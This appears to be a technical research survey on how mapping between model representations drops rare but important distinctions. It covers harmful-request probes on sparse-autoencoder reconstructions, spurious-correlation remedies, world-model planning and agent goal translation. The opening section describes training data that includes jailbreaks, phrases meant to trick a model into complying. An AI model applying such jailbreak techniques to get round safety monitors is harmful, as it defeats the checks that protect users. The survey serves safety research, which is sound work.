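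The training data combined harmful requests with harmless instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, phrases meant to trick a model into complying, to some harmful requests and turned some into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless transformations that the probes had not seen.

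Probes on the original activations were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Using reconstructions instead lowered the AUROC by these amounts:

| Autoencoder | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar data, the probe on the general autoencoder's reconstructions put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. On familiar data, the reconstructions seem to have lost almost nothing, so the comparison should include kinds of request that the probes were not trained on.

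The DeepMind researchers conclude that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. That is plausible, but the reconstructions may have kept the information and made it harder for a probe to learn a rule that generalizes. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar requests would test this. If it also did worse than a probe trained on the original activations, the information would be missing.

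We also don't know whether rarity caused the distinction to be lost. Training the autoencoder further on chats recovered only about a fifth of what was lost. Adding the probes' own training requests to that further training made no clear difference, although the results were noisy. We would expect adding them to help if the autoencoder had simply seen too few harmful requests.

The study also shows that a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. In an early version of the data, only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed this by examining the autoencoder's latents and corrected the formatting.

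### Distinctions that a classifier encodes but does not use

Classifiers often fail on rare groups even though their representations contain the information needed to classify them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on pictures in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. On the worst combination of bird and background, the network was right only 38.4% of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with grey, its accuracy was 94% even on the kind of bird it recognized less well. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its answers relied heavily on the background.

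This network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures whose top half was an easy handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half was harder to classify. When the top half always predicted the correct answer during training, the networks later misclassified every picture whose halves disagreed. But when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a balanced probe could still classify that half accurately from the networks' activations.

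In the exception, the source never properly encoded the distinction. The bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognize than a digit. The probe could not read the bottom half with high accuracy when the top half always revealed the answer, but it could when the two halves disagreed in 1% of the training pictures. A source may therefore need only a small number of informative examples in its own training to learn a distinction.

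Last-layer retraining makes use of information that a network has learned but does not use. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with group-robust training, which minimizes the worst-group loss. They used the waterbird pictures, celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour (CelebA), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (MultiNLI), and online comments that may be toxic (CivilComments). Each entry gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

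| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 98.1% | 92.9%, 94.2% | 91.4%, 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9%, 95.3% | 88.3%, 91.3% | 88.9%, 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9%, 82.8% | 74.7%, 82.1% | 77.7%, 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6%, 92.1% | 70.1%, 87.2% | 69.9%, 88.9% |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as group-robust training of the whole network. Its average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than that of ordinary training.

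Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining helps in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class gather at one point. The majority would then determine where that point was, and retraining on new examples might correct the bias. But they found little sign of collapse on the same four datasets, even after three times the usual amount of training. They then varied the balance between groups and found that retraining helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, so the benefit comes mainly from the better balance.

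Retraining the last layer also has limits. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports a test on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. In the test set, that means about 103 more cancers caught and about 275 more false alarms. Le and colleagues also found individual neurons that responded to both the lesion and the patch. A new last layer can change the weight of such a neuron, but it can't separate the two signals.

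### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the source does not encode the distinction, researchers can try an earlier layer, choose another source, or train the source on more examples of the rare category. If the distinction reaches the receiver but the receiver does not use it, they can retrain the receiver's last layer on mapped activations balanced across categories. They could also train a separate probe on the mapped activations to flag rare cases without changing the receiver.

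If the map dropped the distinction, the most direct remedy is to train the map to do well on its worst group. For a map $T$ with an average loss of $L_g(T)$ on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_T \max_g L_g(T)$$

A standard method gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two steps. It increases the weight of groups with high losses, and then adjusts the map to reduce the weighted loss. The weights change according to

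$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}$$

where $\eta$ controls the speed of the change. Suppose that ordinary and dangerous requests start with weights of 0.5 each, that their losses are 0.1 and 5, and that $\eta$ is 0.2. The new weight on dangerous requests is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.2\times 5}}{0.5\,e^{0.2\times 0.1} + 0.5\,e^{0.2\times 5}} \approx 0.73$$

Suppose that the next adjustment to the map lowers the loss on dangerous requests to 2 but raises it on ordinary ones to 0.3. The second update is then

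$$\frac{0.73\,e^{0.2\times 2}}{0.27\,e^{0.2\times 0.3} + 0.73\,e^{0.2\times 2}} \approx 0.79$$

The weight on dangerous requests rises more slowly because the losses are now closer together. If the loss on dangerous requests fell below the loss on ordinary ones, weight would move back to the ordinary requests. In ordinary training, dangerous requests would have a weight of 0.001 throughout.

A lower worst-group loss does not prove that the distinction has returned. In the earlier example, the receiver places the two categories a distance of 3 apart, but the source does not separate them. A map trained to minimize the average loss has a squared error of about 9 on each dangerous request. A map trained to minimize the worst-group loss sends both categories to the midpoint, where the squared error is 2.25 on every request. The worst-group loss is three quarters lower and the average loss is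 250 times as high, but the receiver still cannot tell the categories apart. This is a good reason to compare the probes before retraining.

Group-robust training also cannot help if the loss does not depend on the distinction, as when the receiver only identifies languages. Researchers would then have to use direct matching, which works only if the receiver separates the categories, or add the error of a probe on the mapped activations to the loss.

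### Overfitting to a few rare examples

A large network can memorize a small group's training examples, so its training loss on that group doesn't show how well it will classify new examples from the group. Sagawa and colleagues found that with standard settings, networks trained with either ordinary or group-robust methods classified almost every training example correctly. On CelebA, both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

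A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorization and raised the group-robust network's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, while its average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5%. The same penalty did not help ordinary training, whose worst-group accuracy was 37.8%. On the waterbirds, it lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. As in the earlier examples of penalized maps, a network with limited capacity that is trained on the average loses accuracy on the rare group. Whether a strong penalty helps or harms a rare group therefore depends on the training objective.

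Sagawa and colleagues also proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. This gives more weight in training to small groups, whose test results tend to be much worse than their training results. In one of their waterbird networks, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

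A stitching layer can overfit even though it has fewer weights than a whole network. An affine map between representations of 4,096 numbers has nearly 17 million weights, so it can almost always reproduce the receiver's activations exactly for 56 rare examples, even if it would not do so for a new one.

### Balanced data, cost weights and capacity

Simpler methods fix the weight of each group in advance. Hill and colleagues describe three ways to do this for classes, and the same methods work for groups. Subsetting discards common examples until the groups are equal, which would reduce a million requests, 1,000 of them dangerous, to 2,000. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws rare examples more often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples, which has the same effect on average.

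The weights can also reflect how much harm an error does. If mishandling one dangerous request does as much harm as mishandling 10,000 ordinary ones, its loss can count 10,000 times as much. Dangerous requests would then make up about 91% of the total weight.

The ridge example shows that balancing can restore most of a distinction that a penalty has shrunk. When dangerous requests were one in a thousand, the map kept 8% of the gap, and its squared error on each dangerous request was 7.6. With equal weight on both groups, the map keeps 96% of the gap, and its squared error is about 0.004 on every request of either kind. In this case, balancing also lowers the average error at real frequencies, from 0.0076 to 0.0041.

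Balancing does increase the error on common text when the two groups need different maps. In the earlier example of common and rare languages, it raises the map's single weight from 0.11 to 0.72, although the correct weight for common text is 0.1. The map then keeps much more of the difference between the languages, but its squared error on common text along that direction rises from almost zero to 0.39.

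More capacity can remove this conflict. A map that applies a different matrix to each region of the source's representation could translate both languages correctly, but it would have more weights to learn from the same few rare examples. It would also be less useful for comparing networks.

### Autoencoders for rare concepts

For a sparse autoencoder, the equivalent of balanced sampling is to train on text in which the rare concepts are common, so that the autoencoder is more likely to use some of its limited number of latents for them. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) searched a large corpus for passages similar to a small sample of text on a subject, then trained a general autoencoder further on those passages. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of related text. The resulting autoencoder had latents for more of the rare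 words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

They also tested whether such autoencoders help correct a biased classifier. The classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing latents related to gender raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession from 24.4% to 76.0% with general autoencoders and to 88.5% with specialized ones. When the researchers also retrained the classifier after removing the latents, accuracy was 89.0% with general autoencoders and 89.5% with specialized ones, so most of the specialized autoencoders' advantage disappeared.

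Specialization helped more when there were fewer latents. With an eighth of the latents, the general autoencoders reached only 57.1% even after retraining, while the specialized ones reached 88.5%.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a loss that emphasizes the worst examples without any group labels:

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $t$ controls how much weight large losses get. The result is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero and approaches the largest loss as $t$ grows. If 999 requests have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the result is 0.105 for $t$ near zero, 1.57 for $t = 2$, and 4.3 for $t = 10$.

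In a small autoencoder trained on children's stories, a very large $t$ reduced the maximum error and the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. It also requires more computation and can make training unstable. The researchers applied the loss to batches of 64, and a category that makes up one in a thousand examples would be absent from about 94% of such batches.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens. These explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than general autoencoders of the same size. Less of the remaining error was predictable from the activations, which suggests that fewer features were missing. But explained variance is an average, and the paper leaves tests of practical benefit to later work. The harmful-intent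 study is also a reason for caution, because further training on chats recovered only a small part of what had been lost.

### Training without group labels

Most of these methods require someone to know the groups, but some newer ones use the model's own mistakes instead. Hill and colleagues analyse one called automatic feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer and weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer (the method also adjusts for class size). With $\gamma = 5$, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts 70 times as much as one with a probability of 0.95. They conclude that the method works by balancing the groups indirectly. It can also give mislabelled examples a high weight, since a good model will often predict a different label for them.

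Other methods first search for groups and then train on them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search that found a group on which the model performed poorly and in which many patients had pacemakers. Group-robust training on the groups from this search raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. The improvement is small, but the researchers used the pacemaker labels only in the final test. *AIA²* instead creates more training examples for groups that have too few.

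Li and colleagues used the groups CAPRA estimated in five existing training methods and tested each method on three kinds of medical image. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, for instance from 51.5% to 69.9% with group-robust training on retinal photographs. But balanced accuracy fell in four combinations. For last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, both measures fell, balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%.

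Kirichenko and colleagues point out that many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) argues that this leaves models vulnerable to failing on groups that nobody has listed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the medically important groups changed with new variants and vaccines. The paper's method, MARLA, combines weighted examples with a restricted, low-rank change to the model. It improved worst-group accuracy even without group labels for choosing settings.

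No published experiment appears to have used any of these methods to train a stitching layer. Stitching research generally reports averages. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), for example, measures the stitching penalty as a difference in average test error, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives limits on the overall error of a stitched model.

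There is no obvious technical obstacle to testing whether training can restore a lost distinction. Only the stitching layer needs training, much like the last layer in last-layer retraining. Researchers could train one stitching layer on the average loss and another on the worst-group loss, using data with naturally rare categories, such as the satellite photographs that Mai and colleagues balanced before use. They could then probe the mapped activations to see whether the second layer had restored a distinction or only spread the error more evenly. Without group labels, they could give more weight to inputs on which the stitched network and the original receiver disagree.

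## When does a lost distinction change what an agent pursues?

A lost distinction changes an agent's choice when the agent's goal gives the merged states very different values and some available action can lead to the worse one. Rare states can meet both conditions as easily as common ones. The argument for this is mostly mathematical, and the experiments used simulated robots and simple games, not maps between language models.

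### Translating a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for the need to restate a goal in a new ontology. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the goal no longer specifies any states.

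De Blanc represents a goal as a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each old state $s$. A map $\phi$ turns each new state $s'$ into a set of probabilities for the old states. The value of the new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

$$(U\circ\phi)(s') = \sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $a$, a table $T^a$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. He also fits a map $\psi$ in the opposite direction, from old states to new ones. If the two maps are good, either model can simulate the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give the new model's own prediction. The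 maps should therefore minimize

$$\sum_a \Big[D(T_1^a\,\|\,\psi T_0^a\phi) + D(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\psi)\Big] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. For each state, $D$ takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adds up the results. (This version follows de Blanc's description. His printed formula has extra factors in the last two terms, apparently by mistake.)

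He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values, and the best result was:

| New place | Old place it maps to | Translated value |
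|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal does not change, because the right end is still the only place with any value. A goal of standing in the old second place would become vaguer, because the new second place would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

De Blanc's criterion counts every state equally. If $\phi$ split the new right end evenly between the old right end and its neighbour, the old model would predict that an agent at the new right end sees the end of the corridor only half the time, when it always does. This mistake would add 1 bit to the observation term, however rarely the agent goes there. A map learned from experience would weight the mistake by how often the agent visits that state. If the agent had spent one step in a thousand there, the same mistake would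 add 0.001 bits to the average.

But de Blanc's criterion doesn't refer to the goal either. It protects distinctions that affect predictions, whether or not they matter to that goal.

### Distinctions the map lost and distinctions the goal never drew

If $\phi$ sends two new states $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ to the same distribution over old states, their translated values differ by

$$\sum_s \big[\phi(s\mid s_1') - \phi(s\mid s_2')\big]\,U(s) = 0$$

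because every term in brackets is zero. This holds for every $U$, so making the old goal more extreme can't help. If the two distributions differ at all, some utility function will value the states differently, though perhaps only slightly.

A translated goal can value two new states equally either because the map lost a distinction or because the old ontology never made it. Suppose a household robot's old ontology includes the states "person asleep" and "person unconscious", and its goal is to call for help in the second case. If the new states for both map to "person asleep", the map has lost a distinction the goal depends on, and a better map could restore it. But if the new ontology separates two causes of unconsciousness that the old one did not, both new states correctly map to "person unconscious", and the translated goal values them equally. No map could do better, so someone has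 to decide whether the difference matters.

Translating a state into the other ontology and back helps to separate these cases. In de Blanc's corridor, the old end places always return to themselves and the old inner places do so about 85% of the time, so most of the old distinctions survive. Starting from the new ontology, the middle place returns to itself only 28% of the time, because the old ontology has no equivalent of it.

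### A choice that depends on one case in a thousand

Suppose that an agent can choose between two actions. Action A is worth 1. Action B usually leads to an outcome worth 2, but with probability 0.001 it leads to a disaster worth −10,000. The true value of B is

$$0.999\times 2 + 0.001\times(-10{,}000) = -8.002$$

so the agent should choose A. If its map sends the disaster to the ordinary outcome, the agent values B at 2 and chooses B.

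The merger changes this choice only if the disaster is severe enough. If the disaster is worth $x$, B is worth $1.998 + 0.001x$, which is less than 1 only when $x$ is below −998. With a disaster worth −500, the agent would choose B with or without the merger. For a disaster with probability $p$, the threshold is $2 - 1/p$, so a disaster ten times rarer must be about ten times worse for the merger to affect the choice. In this example, the merger can raise the average log loss by at most 0.0114 bits, whatever $x$ is.

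A map may also lose only part of the distinction. Suppose it gives the disaster state a probability $m$ of being a disaster and a probability $1-m$ of being the ordinary outcome. The agent then values B at

$$2 - 10.002\,m$$

and chooses correctly if $m$ is more than about 10%. An agent can therefore make the right choice with a very poor map, if the stakes are high enough. But if the map kept only 8% of the difference in value, as it did with the gap in the earlier ridge example, the agent would value B at about 1.2 and still make the wrong choice.

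### Why optimisation can make merged states more common

The probability of a disaster often depends on the agent's choices. Suppose that B includes a precaution that costs 0.1 and lowers the probability of disaster from 10% to 0.1%, and that researchers fit the map to data from agents that take the precaution. An agent that cannot tell the disaster from the ordinary outcome sees only the precaution's cost, so it stops taking the precaution. Disasters then become a hundred times more common than in the data. The agent expects 2.1 from B, but the true value is about −998.

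You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, analyse this kind of change for world models, which are networks that predict how a representation will change after each action. A planner uses such a model to compare possible sequences of actions. Let $\delta_\mu^2$ be the model's average squared error on its training data, and $\delta_\nu^2$ its average squared error on the states that the planner considers. If no state is more than $w$ times as common for the planner as in the data, then

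$$\delta_\nu^2 \le w\,\delta_\mu^2$$

In the precaution example, $w$ is 100. With the map from the ridge example, the average squared error from the lost distinction would rise from 0.0076 to about 0.76. If the planner considers states that never occur in the data, the error has no upper limit, because a model that fits the data perfectly can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

You and colleagues also prove that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best plan by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans considered. In the choice between A and B, the merger causes a gap of 10.002, so the bound is about 20, and the agent loses 9.002 by choosing B. The planner favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, and merging a disaster with an ordinary outcome produces this kind of error.

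In one set of experiments, the success rates of world models trained from different random starts varied by 14 percentage points, but one-step prediction error on held-out data was almost uncorrelated with success. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) similarly warns that a planner can concentrate on errors that are rare in the data, though not every optimised plan leaves the range of the data.

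### Good predictions and poor decisions

Reinforcement learning researchers call the general problem objective mismatch, because they train a model to predict well but then use it to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that has to balance a pole. On data from the full range of states, the models' predictive accuracy was not clearly related to the reward an agent earned by using them.

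Lambert and colleagues then took a model with a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its weights, to reduce the reward without making predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the average log-likelihood of the model's predictions improved slightly. Because they searched for such a model, the result shows that these models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them.

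They also tried giving more weight to training examples close to an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce. This requires someone to know a good path in advance. It could also make a rare disaster harder to learn about, because an expert seldom goes near one, so examples of it would get very little weight. Weighting examples by how much harm an error would do would give those examples more weight. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many other proposed solutions.

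In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one of their world models, LeWorldModel, without the term that normally keeps its representations spread out, and the representations collapsed. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, since representations that hardly vary are easy to predict, but success fell on all four simulated tasks. This collapse affected the whole representation, not just a rare category.

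They also tested which prediction errors affect decisions in models that had not collapsed. They compared 300 possible action sequences from each starting point and split the prediction error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that distorted the differences between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the choice of sequences more than correcting only the common part, even though it left a larger total error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel on two tasks, correcting the common part helped more, so the result depends on the setting. None of these experiments varied how rare a state was.

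### Which states are safe to merge?

A stricter approach is to merge states only if doing so cannot harm the agent's decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1. If an agent merges only states with the same $Q^*$ for every action, it loses no expected reward.

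Few states match exactly, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow small differences. They merge two states only if

$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every action } a$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that plans with the merged states loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in every state. The frequency of the states does not appear in either formula. If we rescale the example of A and B so that the disaster is worth 0 and the ordinary outcome 1, the two differ by 1, which is far too much for any useful $\varepsilon$. The rule therefore keeps them apart, however rare the disaster is.

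However, one large stake makes small differences look negligible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005, which is about 50 in the original units. The rule could therefore still merge outcomes worth 1 and 2.

Another drawback is that computing $Q^*$ requires solving the agent's problem before simplifying it. Abel and colleagues also consider merging states with similar rewards and similar transitions, which doesn't require $Q^*$, but the resulting bound is much weaker and grows with the number of states. For 1,000 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards and transition probabilities would have to match to within about six millionths for the bound to be informative.

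The effect of a merger also depends on how the agent values the merged state. Abel and colleagues give it a weighted average of the rewards of the states it contains. If the agent averaged the disaster and the ordinary outcome, weighted by their real frequencies, it would value the merged state at −8.002 and correctly avoid B. But if another action, C, always led to the ordinary outcome, the agent would value C at −8.002 too and choose A, although C is worth 2. Averaging therefore makes the agent too cautious, whereas mapping the disaster to the ordinary outcome makes it reckless. Both mergers violate the rule, so the bound does not cover them.

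Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set a requirement for the agent's whole model of the world. Let $v$ be a function that gives each state a value, and let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Planning repeatedly updates the value of a state to

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

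where $A$ is the action that the policy chooses, $r$ is the immediate reward and $S'$ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same updates for all of them. It can ignore any distinction that makes no difference to these updates.

Unlike log loss, this criterion takes stakes into account. Suppose a model gives the disaster a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Its average log loss rises by only 0.0085 bits, but its estimate of B's value is 1.99 instead of −8.002, an error of nearly 10. Training on value equivalence would penalize that error heavily, provided the data include the disaster and the chosen functions give it a low value.

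Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to maximize likelihood, the usual method, on two grid games and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when they had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximizing likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available.

### What do natural latents guarantee for rare states?

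The criteria so far depend on a goal or apply to a particular pair of models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for concepts that will translate into another agent's model whatever concepts that agent uses. They assume that two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latents to explain $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent here is any unobserved variable in an agent's model, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's code.

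A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that, once the latent is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Redundancy requires that either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to work out the latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both, because two separate portions of the gas have the same temperature and are otherwise nearly independent.

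Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. When the conditions hold exactly, rare values translate as reliably as common ones. When they hold only approximately, the guarantee is

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ for someone who knows Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$. The right side combines the errors in mediation and redundancy.

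In their example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. One latent is the coin's bias, and the other is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. That is more than the entropy of any yes-or-no distinction rarer than about one in 60, so the bound would allow such a distinction to disappear completely.

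The bound would have to be below 0.0114 bits to rule out the complete loss of a one-in-a-thousand distinction, and even then part of the distinction could be missing. Getting the bound that low in the coin example would take about 100,000 flips per batch, because the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of flips.

Exact natural latents are also fragile. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two copies of a random bit. If one copy has a 1% chance of being replaced by another random bit, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer any informative fact that you can determine with certainty from each copy alone. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives the smallest possible errors for two signals that follow bell curves. If the signals are almost perfectly correlated, at least one of the errors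 must be about a fifth of a bit, which is 18 times the entropy of a one-in-a-thousand distinction.

The guarantee can fail even more badly if the agents' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated and gives copying a probability of about $2^{-50}$. For the second agent, a latent that records nothing is natural to within a billionth of a bit. But if the channel copies its input, that latent omits the million bits that the input and output share.

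A commenter suggests that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis instead of one for the mixture. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers another possible protection, using latents that remain natural when a mixture's component weights change. Such a latent is approximately natural for each component separately, including a rare one. As with worst-group loss, someone has to identify the components first.

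### Goals that nobody has listed

Protecting the distinctions that matter for a goal requires some knowledge of the goal, but future goals are often unknown. Merging any two states is harmful for some goal, such as one that gives the first state a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. Grimm and colleagues prove a similar result for models. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect model remains, so no simplified model is safe for every goal.

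One reply is that goals don't have to be listed individually. Grimm and colleagues show that a model that gives the right updates for a set of value functions also does so for all their weighted sums. If an agent represents every value as a weighted sum of ten features, the model only has to give the right updates for those ten. The result requires exact equivalence, however. If the model has an error of 0.001 on one feature and a goal gives that feature a weight of 10,000, the error in the goal's value can be as large as 10.

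Another reply is to prepare for a range of likely goals. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops ways to merge states with guarantees for a distribution of tasks. But a rare goal can have the same problem as a rare state, because it has little weight in the distribution.

De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a goal in one ontology they understand and translate it into many others before turning the agent on. This would let them check the translations in advance, but his method takes too much computation for large ontologies.

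A designer can also make an agent cautious without knowing which distinctions matter. You et al. propose adding a penalty to the predicted cost of any plan that leads far from the training data. If a map merges states, the agent would have to measure that distance in the source representation, because a disaster mapped to an ordinary state would then look familiar. The penalty would also discourage harmless new actions, and would do little about disasters that are rare but present in the data.

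An agent can keep its original representation as well as the mapped one. If its goal changes, it can fit a new map that preserves the distinctions the new goal needs. This takes extra storage and computation, and the new map cannot reverse anything the agent did before someone noticed that the old one was inadequate.
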